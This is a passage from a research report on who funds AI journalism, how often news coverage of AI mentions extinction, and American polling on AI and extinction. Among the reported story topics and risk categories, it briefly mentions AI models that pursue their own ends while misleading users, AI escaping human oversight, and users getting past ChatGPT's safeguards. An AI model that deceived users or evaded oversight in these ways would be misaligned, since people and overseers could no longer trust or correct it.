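| Coefficient Giving | Tarbell Center | $23.1 million, 2023–26 | Fellowship and general costs (2023 grant) | Tarbell says donors have no editorial control |
| Jaan Tallinn | Tarbell Center | $2.1 million | General support (2026 grant) | The same |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | Tarbell Center | $593,334 | Tarbell's programmes | The same |
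| Future of Life Institute | Tarbell Center | $150,000 | Tarbell's programmes | The same |
| Tarbell Center | Fellows in newsrooms | $60,000–$110,000 each | Nine months of reporting on AI | Newsroom controls the work; Tarbell asks it to disclose the support |
| Tarbell Center | Individual reporters | $1,000–$20,000 each | Stories on six AI subjects | Must be original reporting |
| Tarbell Center | NPR's Power and Influence team | $250,000 | AI, politics, money and power | NPR keeps editorial control |
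| Tarbell Center | *Machine Gods* | $480,000 | New show about AI | The show keeps editorial control |
| Open Philanthropy | Mordechai Rorvig | $110,000 | Reporting on computer science, AI and AI safety | None announced |
| Open Philanthropy | The Argument | $1 million | Journalism on growth and related policies | None announced |
| Humanity AI | Pulitzer Center | $500,000 | Training and connecting journalists who cover AI | None announced |
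| OpenAI and Microsoft | Newsrooms, through Lenfest | $10 million, 2024 | Using AI in news organisations | Half in product credits; newsrooms share what they learn |
| OpenAI | Newsrooms, through Lenfest | $10 million, 2026 | The same | Half in product credits |

Adding these amounts would count some money twice, because Tarbell pays for its fellowships and grants out of the donations in the first four rows. The Pulitzer Center also has other donors, so it may spend more on AI reporting than the $500,000 listed.

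## Does the money shape what is reported?

In *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (15 October 2025), NBC News reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. The subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, were part of OpenAI's court battle with Elon Musk. The nonprofits said the demands were too broad and looked like intimidation.

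The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and the story mentioned the Future of Life Institute, one of Tarbell's donors. Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the reporting, not about the reporting itself. NBC then quietly added a note to the article disclosing the connection.

Readers should have had that note from the start, because the institute had an interest in the story and was helping to pay the person who wrote it. But the institute provided only about 0.6% of Tarbell's recorded income.

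The accusation against OpenAI would also have become public without Tarbell. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the AI safety nonprofit Encode, had described his own subpoena in a viral post the weekend before NBC's article. Krietzberg's *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (2025), published in Puck a day before NBC's article, noted that an OpenAI executive had played down the subpoenas as routine fact-finding. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* gave much the same account. NBC's article showed that at least seven groups had received subpoenas, and a reporter who knew the AI safety world may have found them easier to reach.

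Critics of Tarbell make four claims that are easy to confuse: donors control what fellows write, Tarbell chooses reporters and subjects to suit its donors, its money makes newsrooms publish more about the dangers of AI, and newsrooms hide the connection. The NBC case is good evidence only that a newsroom failed to disclose a connection.

### Do donors control the articles?

There is no public evidence that a Tarbell donor has ordered, changed or stopped a story. People at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media told Tani that fellows work under the newsroom's own editors, although none would discuss it on the record. Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, said it "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". Naina Bajekal, the communications director of Coefficient Giving, said the foundation is not involved in coverage decisions. She used to be executive editor of TIME, which has had four Tarbell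 fellows.

All of these people have an interest in saying so. Stronger evidence comes from the Washington Examiner, which is hostile to the programme but accepts that fellows' articles go through the same fact-checking as everyone else's. Tani also has doubts about the programme, but he credits fellows with real scoops and says that some of their work was positive about AI or critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Tarbell's two largest donors have invested in Anthropic, so they had a financial reason to stop the critical stories if they could. But Tani does not say how many critical stories there were, and a few could have appeared even if the coverage was gentler overall.

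Research on other foundations also suggests that direct control is rare. *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (Scott, Bunce and Wright, 2019) examines nonprofit news about international affairs, a field that depends heavily on foundations. It draws on 74 interviews carried out in 2017 with representatives of ten foundations and of nine organisations that pass foundation money to journalists, and with 47 people at 13 news outlets. The foundations generally did not try to influence what the journalists wrote.

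Foundations that fund journalism have a selfish reason not to interfere with it. A foundation that wants the public to care about a disease gains more from an article in a trusted newspaper than from an advertisement, but the article loses its value if readers suspect that the foundation dictated it. *What's Wrong with Philanthro-Journalism?*, a research summary in Nieman Reports, says that even the appearance of interference would damage the newsrooms that foundations support.

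Scott and colleagues cite earlier research in which some donors telephoned newsrooms to suggest stories or criticise published ones. In a study of investigative outlets in Africa, journalists worried that a funder who disliked their approach would not renew a grant. That worry can change what journalists write even if the funder never contacts the newsroom.

A Tarbell fellow might feel something similar. Placements can run for an extra year, according to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*, and a freelancer who has had one grant may want another. Nobody has reported that a fellow softened or sharpened a story for this reason, but outsiders would find it hard to tell.

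### Who chooses the reporters and the subjects?

The critics' best argument is that a donor can shape coverage of AI by influencing who writes about it and which parts of the subject they cover, without editing their articles.

Media researchers distinguish two kinds of independence. Operational autonomy is journalists' control over their daily work, and allocative autonomy is control over a news organisation's goals and how it spends its resources. Tarbell's firewall protects operational autonomy, but Tarbell's grants still affect how newsrooms spend their resources, which the firewall was not meant to prevent.

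The usual rules of nonprofit news allow donors to pay for coverage of a particular topic. AJI, the journalism institute behind the political news site NOTUS, follows standards from the Institute for Nonprofit News, which let a newsroom accept such money if it keeps control of its coverage and gives donors no right to review it. A foundation's grant can therefore lead a newsroom to have two reporters on AI and none on housing without breaking any of these rules.

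Tarbell also screens fellowship applicants before newsrooms choose among them. For the 2027–28 fellowship, applicants take a work test in December and January, then have an interview with Tarbell. Those it approves meet the newsrooms, which decide whom to accept.

Tarbell says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", but people disagree about what counts as understanding AI. An applicant who called it "spicy autocomplete", as Cory Doctorow does, might seem ignorant to an interviewer who expects human-level machines within ten years, and sensible to one from the AI ethics camp. Tarbell could unintentionally favour people who share its donors' worries, much as Luke Kemp said funders had done in research on existential risk. This is a guess about the interviews, and there seem to be no public figures on how sceptical applicants fare.

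Tarbell's defenders have several replies. One is that it recruits well beyond the effective altruists' forum. Tarbell Center's *Tarbell AI Journalism Fellowship* (2025), an advert on the National Association of Hispanic Journalists' careers site, was for "early and mid-career journalists" and had more than 6,500 views. Another is that newsrooms can end the arrangement. Semafor, where Tani works, ended its agreement after several weeks without publishing any of its Tarbell fellow's work, though Tani does not say why.

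Tarbell interviews and trains reporters for many newsrooms at once, and its partners include CBS News, NPR, Fortune and Scientific American. If its selection has a bias, the same bias could turn up in all of them. Every employer selects, and a newspaper that hires its technology reporters from business magazines will also get people with a certain outlook. But that bias affects only one newspaper, and its competitors may have different ones.

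Transformer, which Tarbell publishes, is a clearer case of selection because it openly has a point of view. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* sets out some core views and promises "vibrant debate" beyond them and editorial independence from its funders. If Coefficient Giving already likes the publication's outlook, it has no need to tell the writers what to think.

### What did the fellows write about?

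The Washington Examiner's review of articles by the 2025 fellows is the closest thing to evidence of selection. It found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics, and that many of their angles were popular with safety advocates in the effective altruism movement.

The examples do not fit that description well. They include chatbots that might encourage self-harm or eating disorders, leaks of sensitive data, deepfakes, students cheating with AI, bigotry in AI models and the energy use of data centres. Most of these are concerns of the AI ethics camp. Only one listed subject, AI models that pursue their own ends while misleading users, is close to the argument about extinction. If the money influences these reporters, it may be making them more critical of AI in general without making them write much about human extinction.

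The review gives no totals and does not compare the fellows with other reporters at the same newsrooms. The Examiner also mentions studies showing that negative headlines attract far more readers. This weakens its case, because editors would have a reason to want gloomy stories about AI no matter who paid the reporter.

Some fellows wrote both kinds of article. The fellow at the South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese technology company had used AI to make its research more efficient, and a few days later covered a study of how flattery by AI models might harm mental health. The Examiner treats the second article as a qualification of the first, but an ordinary reporter on the subject might write both in a week.

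Scott and colleagues offer better evidence that money can influence which subjects journalists cover, though from a different part of journalism. The foundations and newsrooms they studied talked until they found "areas of alignment", which took a year in some cases and almost three in one. Both sides could then truthfully say that the newsroom was doing work it already wanted to do. But newsrooms usually want to do more than they can afford, so the funder's priorities helped decide which ideas became articles. The result was longer, more explanatory journalism on a few subjects outside the main news agenda.

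Many of those foundations deliberately kept their priorities vague. One representative said that if the foundation announced an interest, "suddenly everyone else wants to do it too". Tarbell instead publishes lists of the subjects it wants to fund. Publishing the lists is fairer to applicants and lets readers see what the money is for, but if the representative is right, it should also have more influence on what reporters propose.

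Most funders in the study also wanted evidence of impact, such as a change in public opinion or policy, which encouraged journalists to think more about outcomes. Tarbell seems to value impact too, since its advert to effective altruists mentioned policy proposals, but it is unclear how much evidence of impact it asks newsrooms to provide.

The comparison has limits. The researchers picked a field in which many outlets could hardly survive without foundations, because the effects would be easier to see there, whereas Bloomberg can manage without Tarbell. Interviews also capture only what journalists and funders say about their work, which may differ from what the articles would show.

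### Does the money produce more coverage?

At the simplest level, the money must shape what is reported, since Tarbell pays people to report on AI full time. Some of the jobs continue after the grant ends. In *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom*, the newsletter Understanding AI told paying subscribers that Tarbell had supported its reporter Kai Williams until that week and that their subscriptions would now cover his salary.

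It is harder to say how much of the reporting would have appeared without the funding. A large newsroom that accepts a free reporter to cover AI might otherwise have hired one or moved somebody from another subject. NBC is less likely to have paid for one itself, because it cut staff shortly after taking on its fellow.

News events can matter far more than grants. In an interview with Rose (2026), *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story is both tough and exciting*, Brett Neely, an NPR editor who oversees AI coverage, said that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had changed the pace of the work and brought much more audience interest. The interview appeared less than a week after news of Tarbell's grant to NPR's Power and Influence team, so the grant can hardly explain the increase.

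Neely's priorities do not sound like those the critics attribute to Tarbell's donors, either. After the resignation, he edited a conversation about why people fear for humanity, meant to separate hyperbole from real concerns. But he also wanted NPR to cover harm that AI is doing now, and not just "whether or not we're building Skynet", the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. It is too early to tell whether the grant will change NPR's coverage, but later coverage can be compared with his remarks.

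The Examiner's other example is The Argument. After receiving a grant from Open Philanthropy, the magazine published articles critical of AI companies and a positive review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. But Open Philanthropy had paid for coverage of economic growth, and the magazine had hired Kelsey Piper, who had been writing about the danger from AI since 2018. Her interest in the subject is a simpler explanation for the coverage than the grant.

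Foundation money can reduce the amount of journalism an outlet produces. Scott and colleagues found that small outlets spent editorial time finding donors, preparing budgets and reporting to funders. One editor complained, "I am not an accountant." A newsroom with a Tarbell fellow probably avoids much of this work, since Tarbell raises the money itself.

### Do readers know who is paying?

In March 2026 TIME ran a cover story about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, written by Billy Perrigo and Harry Booth, whom Tarbell had placed at the magazine. Breaker, a newsletter about the media business, complained that the article championed Anthropic and left out an important detail of Booth's background. In August, Briceno (2026) complained more broadly in the Fox News article *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters* that TIME and The Verge were not telling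 readers that a nonprofit with money from an Anthropic investor paid their AI reporters.

The Examiner suspects the donors of paying to spread fear of AI, while Breaker complains about praise for an AI company. The two suspicions could both be right, because Anthropic presents itself as the cautious company and could benefit if readers feared its less cautious rivals. But the donors' investments alone do not show that the donors influenced the article.

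In *Behind my first TIME cover*, Booth thanks two editors and two fact-checkers, so the article seems to have had normal supervision. He also thanks an Anthropic employee for "deep access"; he had spent three days at the company's headquarters interviewing executives and engineers. Reporters can go easy on a company that gives them access, or come to see things its way, and this would explain a friendly article at least as well as a former fellowship would.

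Harry Booth's staff page at TIME describes him as a reporter in the magazine's London bureau. If Tarbell had stopped paying him by the time he wrote about Anthropic, the case for disclosure is weaker than it was at NBC, where a current fellow wrote about one of Tarbell's donors. News organisations have no shared rule on how long a past grant remains relevant. Vox, for example, promises to disclose only current funding relationships with companies it writes about.

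Independent writers raise a similar problem when they work for newspapers. Jasmine Sun writes a newsletter about AI and the culture of Silicon Valley and has contributed to the New York Times, according to Omidyar Network's *Jasmine Sun*. On her site, Sun lists Omidyar's residency for reporters, two other programmes and her subscribers among her sources of support. She says she has no outside editorial oversight and belongs to no camp, including effective altruism.

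Her list does not include Tarbell or Coefficient Giving. Omidyar is closer to the AI ethics camp, so her case is poor evidence that effective altruists are buying coverage. It does show a gap in disclosure, because readers of her newsletter can find out who supports her, but those who see her work in a newspaper will not know unless the newspaper tells them.

Newsrooms can also have financial ties to both sides. The San Francisco Standard received $150,000 through the Lenfest Institute's AI programme, a partnership with OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Gazetteer SF's *San Francisco Standard is going 'AI-native'*. The Tarbell Center lists the Standard as a partner newsroom, along with The Seattle Times, which is also in the Lenfest programme. The Lenfest money is for building AI tools, so it bears less directly on what reporters write. Still, a reader of either newspaper's coverage of OpenAI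 could reasonably want to know about both ties.

A newsroom could disclose the funding in one sentence under the article. Tani thinks editors should go further and "think twice" before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with an ideological point of view, because trust in the media is low. When he asked a leading thinker on media ethics about Tarbell, that person declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

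Guidance for journalism funders is improving. In November 2026 the Poynter Institute, which trains journalists, released a free toolkit to help funders anticipate and manage conflicts of interest, according to Editor and Publisher's *Poynter releases new conflict of interest guidelines for journalism funders*.

### How could someone test for selection?

A researcher could do a content analysis of every article about AI from newsrooms with a Tarbell fellow. The researcher would hide the names of the reporters and publications, and at least two people would then follow fixed rules to record each article's main subject, whether it mentioned extinction, which organisations it quoted, and how it treated OpenAI and Anthropic.

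A researcher could compare fellows' articles with their colleagues' from the same months. If, for example, colleagues mentioned extinction in 5% of their AI articles and fellows in 10%, the researcher would need about 430 articles from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for significance. Sixteen fellows who each wrote one article a week for nine months would produce more than 600. But articles by the same person tend to resemble one another, so the study might need fellows from two years.

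Even a clear difference between the fellow's coverage and that of other reporters could mislead. An editor might give the fellow all the stories about dangerous AI because the fellow knows the subject, while everyone else writes fewer of them. The newsroom would then publish the same number of these stories as before.

To deal with this, the researcher could compare how coverage changed across whole newsrooms after a fellow arrived with how it changed at similar newsrooms that never had one. Suppose extinction appears in 4% of a newsroom's AI articles before the fellow arrives and 9% afterwards, while the share at the other newsrooms rises from 4% to 8% because of events such as Coxon's resignation. The newsroom with the fellow gained five percentage points and the others gained four, so the fellow would account for about one point at most.

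That comparison would measure the effect of having a fellow, but it would not show whether Tarbell had favoured applicants with certain views. People who worry about AI may be more likely to apply. The best check would be to compare what fellows wrote before they applied with the earlier work of applicants who did well on the work test but failed Tarbell's interview, though only Tarbell knows who those applicants are.

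Nobody seems to have published such a study of Tarbell's fellows. Research on foundation-funded journalism in general has long had the same gap. Scott, Wright and Bunce's *The Future of IRIN* quotes a researcher who observed in 2010 that nobody had done a comprehensive content analysis of such work, and who warned against drawing critical conclusions from anecdotes. In their 2019 study, they still knew of no analysis that could support the claim that foundations divert journalists from deeper problems. Lincoln (2025), reviewing the field, found that research on journalism philanthropy was still limited despite the large sums involved.

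## How much news coverage of AI is about extinction?

In the largest of several counts of press coverage of AI, which covers 27 countries, about 7% of the articles that reported any harm from AI mentioned an existential risk. The articles that mentioned one made up less than 3% of all the AI articles in the sample.

### How researchers count

In a content analysis, researchers choose outlets and dates, search a database for terms such as "artificial intelligence", and discard articles that are mainly about something else. At least two people then sort the rest by fixed rules. If they agree far more often than they would by chance, the rules are probably clear enough for others to use. Sorting 40,000 articles by hand is impractical, so recent studies often use an AI model for most of the work, after checking it against a smaller set sorted by people.

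The answer depends on how researchers find and count articles, and a single figure does not show those choices. A search for "existential risk" misses an article that says only that AI could "wipe out humanity". Automated downloading misses most articles behind paywalls. Researchers must also decide how to count a long story about chip exports that mentions extinction once, near the end. If any mention counts, that story and a column ridiculing the idea each get as much weight as a cover story about the end of the world.

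### Where existential risk ranks

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos began with 1.2 million English-language articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept the 163,314 from national outlets whose political leaning the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated, but could download only 42,853 of these because of paywalls and dead links. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify 16,312 articles that reported at least one negative effect of AI and to sort the effects into categories.

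| Risk | Examples | Share of articles reporting a harm |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election misinformation, damage to journalism | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Loss of privacy, discrimination, copyright infringement | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health, loss of creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual deepfakes, instructions for weapons | 8.3% |
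| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control over AI, AI acting against human interests | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Carbon emissions, water use, mining | 1.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one article could report several risks. About 1,180 of the 42,853 articles that the researchers downloaded, or 2.8%, mentioned an existential risk.

Existential risk ranked fifth of six categories, but its rank among all risks is unknown because the researchers had dropped another six categories that GPT-4o could not recognise reliably. GPT-4o also made mistakes with the six they kept. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 summaries by hand and agreed almost perfectly with each other, whereas GPT-4o put about 15% of the same summaries in a plainly wrong category.

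The study kept a category only if GPT-4o found at least 70% of the cases that people had found. If GPT-4o missed 30% of the existential cases and added no false ones, the true share would be roughly 10%. Any false additions would lower that estimate. The category also covers more than extinction, including a loss of control that leads to war or cyber conflict.

Existential risk made up a smaller share of coverage in Africa than in any other region. The share was about 9% in Europe and the Middle East and 6.7% in North America. The study covers only articles in English, so it is a poor guide to what most Europeans read.

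Counting articles by main subject instead of counting every mention can give a different result. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), researchers in Sweden sorted 74 articles by subject and put nine (12%) under "risk", compared with 16 under ethics and ten under regulation. Their example of a "risk" article is one calling AI a major existential risk, but some of the nine may have been about other dangers. The sample is also so small that a difference of two or three articles would change the ranking.

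### Do left-wing and right-wing outlets differ?

In the 27-country study, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles about harm, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. Outlets rated least biased reported less on nearly every kind of risk.

The gap is modest, and one striking figure behind it may be a fluke. Right-leaning outlets in Oceania mentioned existential risk in 23.1% of their articles, the highest share in the study, and societal risk in 61.5%. Those percentages match three and eight articles out of 13, so the existential risk figure may come from only three articles.

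The same researchers looked more closely at American politics in a second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). It covered the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa over the same period. They found 12,385 articles that reported harm, including 7,893 from 69 American outlets. The two samples probably overlap a great deal, so the second study does not independently confirm the first.

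This time they used seven categories from MIT's AI Risk Repository, a database that combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o did much better with these categories, but extinction shares one with ordinary failures, such as a chatbot that gives unreliable answers. That category appeared in 20% of the American articles. Most of those articles are presumably about software that does not work properly, since the first study found existential risk in only 6.7% of North American articles about harm.

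Right-leaning outlets used the category for stories about AI that might annihilate humankind or take control of civilisation, while left-leaning outlets used it for stories about ChatGPT's lack of a moral compass and how easily people got past its safeguards. Allaham and colleagues illustrate this contrast with quotations but do not count how often each kind of story appeared.

Extinction was not the main worry about AI in right-leaning outlets either. Malicious use came up in 43.1% of their articles and discrimination in 36.1%. Writers who raised discrimination often thought AI was biased against conservatives. One complaint was that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets' stories about discrimination were more likely to be about a mortgage algorithm that turned down applicants of colour, or a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested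 after a facial recognition error.

These findings partly support Garrison Lovely's complaint that the left wrote about discrimination and jobs and neglected extinction. But left-leaning outlets still mentioned existential risk about three-quarters as often as right-leaning ones. A count of national news outlets is also weak evidence about small socialist magazines, which were his main concern.

### Before and after ChatGPT

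The argument that AI could end humanity was almost absent from leading American newspapers shortly before ChatGPT came out. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) examined 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022. Each article discussed AI in its title or first paragraph. Three graduate students coded each one on 40 points.

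Only "a few articles" mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Five mentioned fear of massive job losses. More than half described AI's shortcomings, and a quarter discussed bias or inequality. Terms such as "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and writers who used them were usually complaining about hype. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been a best-seller eight years earlier and Vox had been running Future Perfect since 2018, yet these newspapers still rarely mentioned the threat in their ordinary coverage of AI.

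*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 30 years of AI coverage in the New York Times, which found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for better healthcare.

News coverage of AI used more language about danger after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) used software to look for groups of words associated with danger, such as "risk" and "harm". The share of articles containing at least one such group rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and language of warning became up to three times as common. The method cannot distinguish warnings about extinction from those about cheating in exams. In one of the groups, only about half of the passages clearly connected the danger with AI.

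João Magalhães and Rik Smit analysed coverage of AI in the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes the open letters about pausing AI and preventing extinction. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that all three newspapers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change.

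They call this kind of coverage "mediated technological drama". In it, governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over AI like characters in a play, and journalists take part as well as report. The coverage presents AI as certain to arrive, with uncertain consequences. Magalhães argues that this helped the technology companies, because readers learned to see AI as unavoidable, and that journalists should have given more space to people who want to resist it.

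His criticism also applies to some stories about extinction, because readers still hear that superintelligence is coming, even if they also hear that it might kill everyone. Yudkowsky's demand to shut everything down is an exception, since he insists that governments could stop the technology if they chose to. The university's account gives no figures for how often any of these themes appeared, so the study helps explain the tone of the coverage more than its quantity.

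### A search in June 2023

Brigitte Nerlich, who studies how people talk about science, searched the news database Nexis on 8 June 2023, nine days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement. She found about 200 articles in British newspapers that contained "existential risk" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence", and more than 2,000 in all English-language news (Nerlich 2023, *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*).

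These figures are running totals, starting in 2007 for the British articles and 2005 for the wider set, not counts from the height of the excitement. The British press had therefore published an average of about one article a month. In the wider set, interest rose noticeably from about 2017. Nerlich describes the discussion as exploding in 2023 but gives no figure for that spring.

The true number of British articles about the danger must be higher. The Center for AI Safety's statement refers to "the risk of extinction" and never uses the phrase "existential risk", so the search would have missed a news story that used only the statement's wording. But the search could also pick up articles by people who reject the idea. Nerlich did not count how many articles about AI the same newspapers had published in total, so the result can't be expressed as a share of their AI coverage.

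Her reading of the British articles is more informative than the totals because it shows how few people supplied the warnings. Nick Bostrom appears from 2007. Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, became prominent in 2012, when he helped to found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which some tabloids called a centre for "Terminator studies". Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk followed. Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman became major figures in the coverage only in 2023.

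### Who gets quoted?

In 2018, researchers at Oxford's Reuters Institute found that nearly 60% of British news articles about AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* also cites a Canadian study that found very few critical voices and a review of 30 studies that found mostly positive coverage with an economic slant. Nielsen concludes that reporters often take the industry's claims at face value. Most of this research predates the boom in generative AI.

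Vicsek and colleagues found a similar pattern in the American newspapers. Of their 208 articles, 155 cited someone from a business and 134 cited an expert with no company affiliation. Only eight cited an activist, and seven of those focused mainly on AI's downsides. Articles were mainly positive 71% of the time when everyone quoted had a stake in the product under discussion, compared with 12% when nobody did. A university researcher describing her own invention counted as having a stake, so the positive slant does not come only from companies.

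More recent figures come from CARMA, a firm that measures media coverage for companies. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) analysed 6,006 articles published by 500 large outlets between January and June 2026. Chief executives supplied 30% of the commentary, other senior executives 25%, regulators 22%, academics 14%, and campaign groups and think tanks 3%. These figures may be unreliable, because the report's opening summary attributes "almost half" of the commentary to chief executives, and Sanchis does not explain how the firm coded the articles.

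If the figures are roughly right, readers hear very little about AI from organisations such as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, which share that 3% with the AI Now Institute and every other campaign group. Hendrycks's 2023 strategy of collecting signatures from professors and company heads therefore looks sensible, because reporters already liked to quote such people.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei, one of those company heads, has since become much more prominent. In 2025, he had 4% of the coverage of AI leaders, while Altman had 33% and Musk 27%, according to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*. His share rose to 17% in the first half of 2026. He often warns of catastrophic risks, but Sanchis attributes the rise to Anthropic's disputes with the American government over military AI and export controls. His new prominence therefore gave his warnings a bigger audience,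 but the stories weren't necessarily about them.

### Was there an "AI panic"?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who studies technology coverage, thinks the press helped spread what she calls an "AI panic". In Nielsen's summary, she argues that journalists emphasize claims about extinction and so draw attention away from discrimination, inequality and the environmental harm of AI. She also complains that they failed to tell readers which community the people making those claims came from.

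Others had the same impression. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* says that dystopian depictions of AI have "far outweighed the utopian ones". It quotes Nicholas Diakopoulos, a communication professor, who spoke in 2023 of "the Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI".

Diakopoulos is also one of the three researchers behind the 27-country study, which found that 7% of articles about harm mentioned existential risk. For each article that mentioned it, more than four reported legal or rights-related harm and seven reported societal harm. He and his colleagues concluded that the press cared more about problems people could already see than about superintelligence. They called existential risk a small part of the coverage, though "not entirely insignificant".

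Weiss-Blatt could still be right about what readers noticed. Content analyses usually give every article the same weight, but the New York Times put the Center for AI Safety's statement on its front page, and far more people will have seen it than a report about a bank's new chatbot. A story about the end of humanity is also easier to remember, so someone who reads 20 articles about AI in a month, one of them about extinction, might mention only that one to a friend.

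An average can also hide short periods of heavy coverage. The 1,180 or so articles in the 27-country study come to about 35 a month over nearly three years. If, hypothetically, a fifth of them had appeared in May and June 2023, the monthly number would have been more than three times the average. Readers that spring could reasonably have felt that the topic was everywhere, but the share for the whole period would still be 7%.

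The number of alarming stories can grow while their share of AI news shrinks, if other AI news grows faster. Something like this has happened with reports of actual harm. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a database run by an organisation of mostly rich countries, AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

There is good evidence that 2023 brought a burst of frightening headlines, but also that extinction did not dominate AI coverage. The evidence is also against Weiss-Blatt's suggestion that extinction crowded out other harms. Environmental damage, one of her examples, did get very little coverage, even less than extinction, but stories about jobs, elections and privacy took up far more space than either.

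Her complaint about sources is harder to test, because these studies record whether a person works for a company, a university or a campaign group, but not who funds the work or what movement they belong to. The headlines about the extinction statement in spring 2023 partly support her, since they left out the centre that organised it.

But calling the signatories effective altruists would often have been wrong. Saying who funded the centre would have been more accurate and more useful. A researcher could measure how often reporters mention such funding by checking every article that quotes someone from an organisation funded by Coefficient Giving.

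### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

No published study gives the share of AI news in 2026 that is about extinction. Sanchis tracked 16 common narratives, including "AI as an existential threat", but reports only the four most frequent: AI as a productivity miracle, as something that needs guardrails, as a trusted partner and as an arms race.

Her breakdown of the reasons the media gave for distrusting AI comes closer to answering the question. Job losses made up 20%, misinformation 19%, cybercrime 18% and loss of privacy 15%. AI systems "operating beyond meaningful human oversight" came fifth of eight, with 13%. That category could include a superintelligence that escapes control, but also a benefits system that rejects claims without anyone checking. The danger of AI helping people make biological or chemical weapons, which also worries many in the AI safety camp, made up only 1%. Loss of human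 oversight had been the leading risk in CARMA's figures for 2025, before cybercrime and misinformation overtook it.

AI coverage as a whole became more negative. The share of positive articles fell from 57% in 2025 to 47% in the first half of 2026, while the share of negative ones rose from 13% to 28%. Much of the bad news was about lawsuits, fake images, job losses and the use of AI in war.

Danish business coverage of AI was still fairly positive in 2025. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) examined 498 articles about AI in Danish companies and classed 47% as positive. Articles like these make up much of the ordinary coverage of AI.

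All of these counts end before Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. His post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives" drew more than 110 million views on X, according to Axios. In a repeat of the 27-country study covering that autumn, existential risk would probably account for more than 7% of the articles about harm. It might not rise far in the ranking, though, because the press was also covering cyberattacks, job losses and falling AI shares.

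## What does the public believe about AI and extinction, and how has that changed?

News coverage of AI rarely mentions human extinction, yet nearly half of Americans tell pollsters they are concerned that AI could cause it. The share was 46% in April 2023 and 45% in spring 2026, after three years of open letters, a best-selling book and rapid progress in AI.

Headlines about polls on AI and extinction often conflate four things: how concerned people are, how likely they think extinction is, how high AI ranks among their priorities, and which policies they support. A parent can be very concerned about a disease that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing her child. A voter can expect AI to kill everyone eventually and still choose a candidate based on food prices. Someone who dismisses the risk of extinction may still want strict rules on AI because of deepfakes.

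### The longest series

Few pollsters have repeated the same question about AI for enough years to show whether opinion has changed. Our World in Data, a site that charts long-run statistics, calls comparable data on the subject rare. The best series on extinction comes from the polling company YouGov. Days after the pause letter came out, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

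| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

The second figure is from YouGov (2023), and MarketingProfs, a trade site, reported the low point in late 2024. YouGov (2025) gives both figures for 2025, and YouGov (2026) gives the latest.

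Concern fell and then recovered. Most of the later polls had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of about four points, so a difference between two of them is unlikely to be due to chance only if it exceeds about five and a half points. The rise from 36% to 45% is well above that threshold, but the one-point difference between the first poll and the last could be due to chance. The share who were "very concerned" also hardly changed, from 19% to 18%.

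YouGov asked the same question in 2023 and 2026 but changed the questions that came before it. In April 2023 respondents had just read about technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". In 2026 respondents had first answered a long series of questions about AI, including one on whether they would trust it with decisions about deadly force. YouGov had also switched from sampling all adults to sampling adult citizens. These changes could hide a small rise or fall since 2023.

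Concern may have risen later in 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September, reports that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If liberals are about a quarter of adults and everyone else's views stayed the same, the national figure would have risen by four or five points since 2023. That would be a modest increase, but it would be the first clear sign of more concern than at the start of the series.

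### The same answer to a different questionnaire

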